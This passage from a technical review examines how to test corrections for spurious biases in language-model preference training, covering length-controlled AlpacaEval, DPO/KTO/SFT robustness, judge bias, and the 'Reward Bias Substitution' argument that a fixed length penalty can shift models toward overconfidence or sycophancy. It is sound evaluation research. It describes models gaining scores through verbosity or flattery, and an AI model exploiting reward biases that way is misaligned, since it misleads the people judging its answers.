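The biased policy scores higher whenever more than about 73% of the test pairs follow the bias. A developer who checks only overall accuracy on held-out pairs from a biased dataset may therefore choose the worse policy.

### What each measure misses

The simplest remedy is to report the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pairs, which is 55 points here. But a policy that guesses at random has a gap of zero, so the gap is hard to interpret without the two accuracies. Comparing the accuracies also assumes that both kinds of pairs are equally difficult. If the better response tends to be much better when it is longer but only slightly better when it is shorter, even a policy that ignores length will have a positive gap.

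Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group in a classification task as a combination of a label and a spurious attribute. Preference pairs can be grouped by whether they follow or oppose the bias, so the biased policy's worst-group accuracy is 40%. The main difficulty is that the worst group is often small. If 5% of 1,000 test pairs oppose the bias, accuracy on those 50 pairs has a standard error of about 7 points.

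Accuracy can also improve while the policy relies on a spurious feature as much as before. To measure this reliance, Moya and colleagues computed the average squared difference in implicit reward between two versions of a response that differ only in spurious features. In the emoji task, they added 2,000 ties in two ways. When they continued training a finished DPO policy, accuracy on data without the correlation rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but the squared difference also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. When they trained from the beginning instead, accuracy reached 84.0% and the squared difference fell to 0.7.

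The first policy had probably learned more about safety without learning to ignore emojis. For example, if safety adds 1 to the margin and emojis subtract 2, the policy chooses wrongly. If safety instead adds 3 and emojis subtract 2.2, it chooses correctly, even though emojis affect the margin more than before. The squared difference also has a weakness, because doubling every implicit reward quadruples it without changing any choices.

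All of these measures use existing responses. To see what users would get, researchers have to count how often the feature appears in the policy's own text. One feature can affect how often another appears. Shorter answers have less room for headings and lists, so Ferrara and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the reference policy's lengths before comparing Markdown rates. A stable rate doesn't prove that the policy has no preference. On the MultiPref votes, for example, DPO learned to favour formatted responses while barely changing the Markdown rate.

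Answer quality must be measured separately, and two common measures are oracle reward and win rate. Oracle reward is the average score that an oracle reward model gives the policy's answers, so it reflects any mistakes the oracle makes. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a baseline's, so it depends on both the judge and the baseline. It also counts a narrow win the same as a clear one.

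### How length-controlled win rates work

The length-corrected AlpacaEval results in earlier sections use a method from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval's developers had originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar bias. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could gain from long answers in ways that people would probably not have rewarded. The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

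P(model beats baseline) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ_x ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x. The fitted numbers φ and ψ set how much length and difficulty matter. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

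Dubois and colleagues tested this by comparing a GPT-4 model with its own standard answers. The model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Correcting for length changed these figures to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation doesn't show that the bias is gone, because Arena's voters also favour long answers.

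The correction covers only length, so flattery or bold text can still raise the score. It can also fail for length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both short and long answers from each model. Suppose a model's answers are 200 tokens longer than the baseline's on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The tanh term is then 0.96 for an answer 100 tokens longer and 1.00 for one 300 tokens longer, which is too little variation for the regression to separate the effect of length from θ. Dubois and colleagues also shrink φ slightly towards zero, to stop developers from gaming the score by cutting off their worst answers. Much of the advantage from length would therefore stay in the corrected win rate in this example.

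### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO compared

Most tests of planted bias compare a correction with DPO. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2025) instead compares three standard training methods that don't try to correct bias: DPO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.

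They built nine datasets from three tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving school mathematics problems, and writing text that obeys constraints. In some datasets, the chosen responses had an unnecessary feature, such as a date. In others, they covered only a narrow part of the task, such as mathematics problems with answers between 1 and 5. The bias affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained 162 models in total, starting from Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on a wider range of examples. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models.

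| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Mathematics: certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Passages: certain common words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Passages: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passages: answer never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
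| Passages: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Constraints: three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |
| Constraints: sentence length and a fixed last word | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Constraints: a banned word and a fixed last word | 0.0% → 0.0% | 11.9% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, because SFT was more accurate on passages and DPO and KTO were more accurate on mathematics. The pattern is different for the change in accuracy from 10% to 90%. DPO never lost more than 3 points. SFT lost 12 points when the answer was never near the start of the passage, and 36 points when the chosen response was always "no answer", which took it from the best of the three methods to the worst. KTO lost 11 points in the "no answer" setting and 5 on the mathematics problems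 with a narrow range of answers.

DPO's accuracy on passages stayed between 28% and 31% in all eight settings, but this may be because training barely changed the model. DPO made one pass through the data, while SFT made three at nearly seven times the learning rate. The comparison includes no untrained model and no model trained without the planted pattern, so we can't tell whether DPO resisted the bias or just learned little. Two of the constraint tasks were also so hard that accuracy had almost no room to fall.

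Larger models weren't consistently more robust either. On the "no answer" data, the 70-billion-parameter model lost the most under SFT, falling from 47% to 7%. Under KTO, it lost only 3 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 23.

### When the judge shares the bias

Suppose a correction makes answers shorter without making them worse, and the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The corrected policy then wins only 40% of its comparisons with DPO, because the correction succeeded in shortening its answers. Published experiments may have this problem, since the oracle that Fisch and colleagues used and the judge that Ferrara and colleagues used on the MultiPref votes both tended to score longer answers higher.

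A judge with high accuracy can still be misled by irrelevant features. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested 18 judges and reward models, mostly by giving the worse response an irrelevant but appealing feature, such as a confident tone. It then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Two reward models had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.0% and 83.1%, but 11% of the first model's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 23% of the second's.

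Not all of these flips are due to bias, since any edit can change a close verdict in either direction. For the first reward model, 288 correct verdicts became wrong, but 243 wrong ones became correct. For GPT-3.5, an old model, 1,087 became wrong and 118 became correct, which is much clearer evidence of a bias.

Ferrara and colleagues avoided the problem for names by removing the signatures before scoring. For length, researchers can use judges with opposite preferences, such as the Llama and Claude judges that Soumik tested. If a correction wins with both kinds of judge, the judges' length preferences are unlikely to explain the result.

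### Settings chosen with information developers lack

A correction usually has at least one setting to tune, and the data used for tuning can decide the result. In the earlier example, a validation set with an 80/20 mix favours the biased policy, while a balanced one favours the unbiased policy. If researchers tune their own method on balanced pairs but use published settings for the others, their method may win because of the validation set. A developer who has only biased data couldn't repeat the result.

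Two experiments described earlier may have had a similar advantage. Fisch and colleagues could tune β with their oracle, and Luo and colleagues tuned every method on correctly labelled pairs.

A validation set that includes pairs opposing the bias may still be too small to identify the best setting. Suppose researchers try 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 60% on opposing pairs, and the validation set has 50 such pairs. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring setting will reach about 73% by chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found a similar problem in classifiers. Choosing a model by validation accuracy helped when the group labels were correct, but the link between validation and test accuracy was fragile. On one dataset with unreliable, automatically generated group labels, it worked about as well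 as choosing a model at random. Methods with fewer settings were less affected.

Some practices reduce the problem. Ferrara and colleagues decided which baselines to run on which data before they saw any results. Moya and colleagues report results for every number of ties they tried, from 100 to 2,000. Readers can therefore see that the method doesn't depend on one lucky choice, but developers still have no rule for choosing the number.

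### From planted biases to natural ones

Datasets with planted biases are cleaner than natural ones. For the emoji task, Moya and colleagues kept only pairs in which exactly one response was safe, both kinds of annotation favoured that response, and the same model had written both responses. For the hotel task, they excluded pairs whose two options were similar in value. Real datasets contain many close pairs, and a bias changes the labels of those pairs most easily.

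The same planted bias can affect two models very differently. With 500 randomly chosen ties, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 74.6% accuracy on hotels under the reversed correlation, while the Qwen model reached 27.2%. The Qwen figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large. Results can also be weaker on natural data. BA-DPO removed most of the shift from planted name preferences but only about half of the lengthening from real votes.

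Natural biases also tend to occur together, as in the single-pair datasets that Curci and colleagues studied, so a test of one feature may miss the others. Researchers can test one feature in natural text by editing the text and comparing the model's choices with people's, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but this requires new human judgments for every feature.

### What a correction costs when there is no bias

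A correction can also do harm when the data is unbiased, and accuracy on biased data is a poor measure of that harm. In the emoji task, the safe response had more emojis in 97.5% of the training pairs, so always choosing the response with more emojis would beat DPO's 96.1% accuracy on similar pairs. Adding 2,000 ties lowered DPO's accuracy to 92.6%, but this 3.5-point drop may have occurred only because the model relied less on emoji counts.

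To measure how much a correction worsens results when there is no bias to correct, researchers have to train both DPO and the correction on unbiased data. They also have to show that the data is unbiased, rather than assume it as Fisch and colleagues did with HH-RLHF. Showing that preferred and rejected answers have the same average length isn't enough, because better answers may tend to be longer.

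Methods should be tested with the settings developers would use without knowing whether the data was biased. If researchers retune R-DPO on unbiased data, the best length penalty may be zero, which makes R-DPO identical to DPO. The test then doesn't show how much a nonzero penalty worsens performance on unbiased data.

A length correction is most likely to do harm on pairs where the longer answer is better because it is more complete. An average over all pairs can also hide this harm, so a fair report gives accuracy on those pairs separately. It also compares the rate of the corrected feature in the method's generated text with the rate in DPO's, since a correction that makes answers shorter than DPO's after training on unbiased data has overcorrected.

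A corrected policy can perform worse than DPO even when a test finds no significant difference between them. If the corrected policy wins 48% of 500 comparisons with DPO, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 44% to 52%. It could be as good as DPO, or it could lose 56% of the time. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point on either side takes about 9,600 comparisons.

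## Can a test show that a bias is gone and not moved?

A correction can weaken the bias it targets but strengthen another that correlates with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* takes its title from this problem. If developers penalise length, for example, the policy may start to sound more certain, because hedging takes words. Developers who measure only length would conclude that the correction had worked.

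### Length and confidence

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.5 points for each standard deviation of extra confidence. In the starting model's responses, both features follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). When the reward is linear, this shifts the average of each feature and leaves the spread unchanged. With a reward of a for length and b for confidence, and a correlation of ρ, the shifts in standard deviations are

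length: (a + ρb)/β
confidence: (b + ρa)/β.

The terms with ρ appear because a policy that favours longer answers also ends up with the other features that longer answers tend to have. The table gives the shifts for β = 1.

| Reward for length | Reward for confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 0 (corrected) | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
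| −1 (penalty too strong) | 0.5 | −1.25 | +1.00 |

Before the correction, the preference for confidence had no visible effect because the policy's longer answers also hedged more. The effect appears once the reward for length is removed. The reward for confidence is the same in every row, so developers who inspect the reward model will find nothing new. A penalty that is too strong can raise confidence even when the reward model gives it no weight. With b = 0, the shift in the last row would still be +0.50.

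Removing the length reward changes confidence by −ρa/β, so if longer answers were more confident, the correction would reduce both biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* counts a change in either direction as redirection, although developers mostly need to worry about features that increase. In some of the paper's mathematical examples, the second bias shrinks.

Similar effects are well known in research on classifier fairness. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study in which improving fairness for one attribute, such as age, reduced it for other attributes in 57.5% of scenarios on average. Another study it cites found that the side effects depended most on how the attributes were correlated.

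### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The main demonstration in *Reward Bias Substitution* uses online training. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
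| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which shows that the penalty caused the changes.

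It is less clear how the penalty caused these changes. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and a model penalized for length may give worse answers whether or not it hedges. The penalty may also have targeted a bias that this reward model didn't have. The researchers note that some recent reward models prefer shorter answers because their developers curated the training data to counter length bias, and they cite the developers of this one.

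They also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged the author of each post to be at fault. Responses that sided with the post's author were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, but their measure of sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

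### Evidence from offline training

R-DPO penalizes the policy for each token. In theory, this has the same optimum as subtracting a fixed length penalty from DPO's implicit reward. At the published strength of α = 0.02, with β = 0.1, adding 50 tokens to an answer divides its odds by about 22,000 compared with DPO's optimum. At α = 0.005, the factor is 12.

When Ferrara and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the MultiPref votes at the published strength, its answers averaged 138 tokens, less than half their length before preference training. Its Markdown rate was 70%, compared with 62% for DPO. They conclude that the pressure on length had moved to Markdown.

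This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run in which the policy had collapsed, and a reward model rated its answers below the starting model's. The Markdown rates are also adjusted to the starting model's answer lengths. This policy's answers averaged 138 tokens, so its few long answers may have counted heavily. At α = 0.005, the Markdown rate was close to DPO's in both the smaller model (63% against 62%) and the larger one (57% for both).

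Ferrara and colleagues see the same pattern in their experiment with signed answers, where declaring only the gender of the name left the preference for black-coded names in place. But that preference was just as strong without the correction, so the bias had not moved.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* gives a clearer example of one feature falling while another rises. The researchers used a 2-billion-parameter reward model to label a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's own responses, then trained that model on the labels with DPO. They tried two length corrections. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that trend.

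| Labels | Length relative to the model before DPO | Exclamation marks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +16% | 0.50 |
| Fixed length penalty | −10% | 0.66 |
| Length trend removed | +9% | 0.62 |

Before DPO, the model used 0.42 exclamation marks per answer. The differences are small, and the researchers give no margin of error. With a second reward model, neither correction increased exclamation marks. In both cases, bold text and paragraph breaks became less common as answers got shorter.

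The labels alone did not reveal the problem. Among pairs that differed in exclamation marks, the chosen response had more of them 68% of the time before the fixed penalty and 59% after it, so the dataset seemed less biased. But the penalty also made the chosen response the shorter one in about three quarters of pairs. Shorter answers usually have fewer exclamation marks, so the 59% share may reflect a stronger preference for exclamation marks at any given length.

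### Why fixed test responses can't settle it

Most reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, as do accuracy tests on held-out preference pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection.

The proof uses one reward model and four starting models. The reward model gives one point each for length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy matters. The correction removes the point for length. In the test responses, the three features are unrelated. In the starting models' own responses, length correlates with the other two in different ways. The table shows a version of the argument with β = 1 and signs chosen so that confidence rises.

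| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same test responses, scores before and after the correction, and true accuracy for each response. Any statistic computed from these, including ranking accuracy and the remaining correlation between reward and length, is therefore identical across the rows. Knowing the true reward of every test response doesn't help, because developers still don't know which responses the trained policy will write. Adding more test responses or labels for more features doesn't solve this problem.

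Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but the policy then behaves as if β had doubled. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, so a policy may look less biased only because training changed it less in every respect. The researchers recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

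The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting model. If they do, and β is known, developers can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would write. This works badly for responses the starting model rarely writes. If it writes a certain kind of answer once in every 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time, even if the trained policy would write it constantly.

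### Testing the policy's own responses

Developers can distinguish the four outcomes by training one policy with the correction and one without it, then comparing the average true reward and the average level of every other spurious feature in their responses. The second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* states that these measurements are enough. Its proof is short because these two comparisons define the outcomes.

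Measuring the true reward is the hard part. In the Gemma experiment, the fixed length penalty raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 58.8% to 61.5% but lowered the uncorrected rate from 57.2% to 50.0%. The model also used more exclamation marks, so the result is a contaminated success by the first measure and a harmful substitution by the second. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, since one that does may reward the same mistakes. Factual questions with known answers avoid this problem but cover only part of what makes a response good.

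The analysis extends to DPO because a DPO policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. The implicit reward can therefore replace the reward model, as long as the ratio π/π_ref stays within finite bounds. On pairs with a single label, DPO's loss pushes the policy toward giving some responses almost zero probability, which may come close to violating this condition.

The impossibility theorem applies directly when developers subtract a feature's contribution from the implicit reward of a finished policy and test the correction with scores that don't change when the same constant is added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Most offline corrections, such as R-DPO, SamPO and tie training, instead change the loss or the data and train a new policy. The researchers expect fixed test responses to be just as uninformative for these methods, but they don't prove it separately.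 The positive result still holds, since it needs only responses from the two policies.

This also limits the held-out gap that Ferrara and colleagues used to judge length corrections. The gap is computed from existing pairs, so even a gap of zero can't show whether the policy's own answers have become more confident or more flattering. AlpacaEval uses the policy's answers, but a win rate alone doesn't show which other features changed.

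### Published corrections under this standard

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and finds that none gives enough evidence to show that a bias was removed without moving elsewhere. In five, including the paper that introduced R-DPO, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured an improvement in the policy's responses but didn't report enough about other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure true reward on the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although reward models often favour confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. The missing measurements don't mean that the corrections in the other 25 works failed.

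The researchers also retested two corrections on five reward models, letting each model pick the best of several responses. One was the length trend correction from the Gemma experiment. The other came from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which some of the same researchers wrote. It uses a linear probe to find and remove the part of a reward model's internal representation that tracks length. That method is meant to make length irrelevant when correctness is the same, so that a reward model picks a right answer over a wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or verbose.

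On AlpacaEval, the trend correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Both figures pool responses to different prompts. But when a reward model is used to choose a response, only answers to the same prompt are compared, and the correlation among those answers can differ from the pooled one.

| Prompt | Length of response | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
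| A | 100 words | 1.0 |
| A | 200 words | 0.0 |
| B | 300 words | 1.5 |
| B | 400 words | 0.5 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between length and score is zero. Yet the shorter answer scores a full point higher on both prompts, so this reward model would always choose it. DPO labels also compare answers to the same prompt, so they would have the same bias.

The retest gave similar results. On AlpacaEval, the four recent reward models all came to prefer shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before, regardless of direction. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models came to prefer longer answers. The length-corrected win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The probe did better, improving results for four of the five reward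 models.

In two cases the decline was larger than the margin of error. The researchers didn't measure the other features, so they can't say whether these declines were overcorrection or harmful substitution. The retest also selected only among existing responses, so training a policy on the corrected scores could have different effects.

### What the test leaves out

Even a careful test covers only the features that developers list. *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and describing a good result as "no substitution within the measured panel". Correcting several features at once leaves fewer features for a bias to move to, but it can still move to one outside the list.

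The test also compares policies with and without the correction, so it detects bias that has moved more readily than bias that was there all along. In the experiment with signed answers, it would find no redirection towards black-coded names, even though the policy signed with them 99% of the time. Developers also need to compare the corrected policy with the model before preference training, or with a target rate if the feature has one.

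Averages can hide changes too. If a policy becomes overconfident on difficult questions and hesitant on easy ones, its average confidence may stay the same. Changes in partly useful features can also be missed. For example, more detail can make an answer better or just longer. The classification counts a feature as legitimate if it carries any information about true reward, so it misses a shift towards detail that only adds length.

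With a finite number of responses, developers have to decide how large a change must be to count. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses the margin of error as the threshold. Small studies have wider margins, so they are more likely to find that nothing moved. Tracking many features makes it more likely that at least one will appear to move by chance. If ten independent features each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

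The result may not carry over to another starting model either, since in the theorem the same correction succeeds with one starting model and fails with another. The researchers recommend testing at least two starting models from different families. If true reward falls, they also suggest trying the correction at partial strength. If a weaker correction improves on the uncorrected policy, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias.
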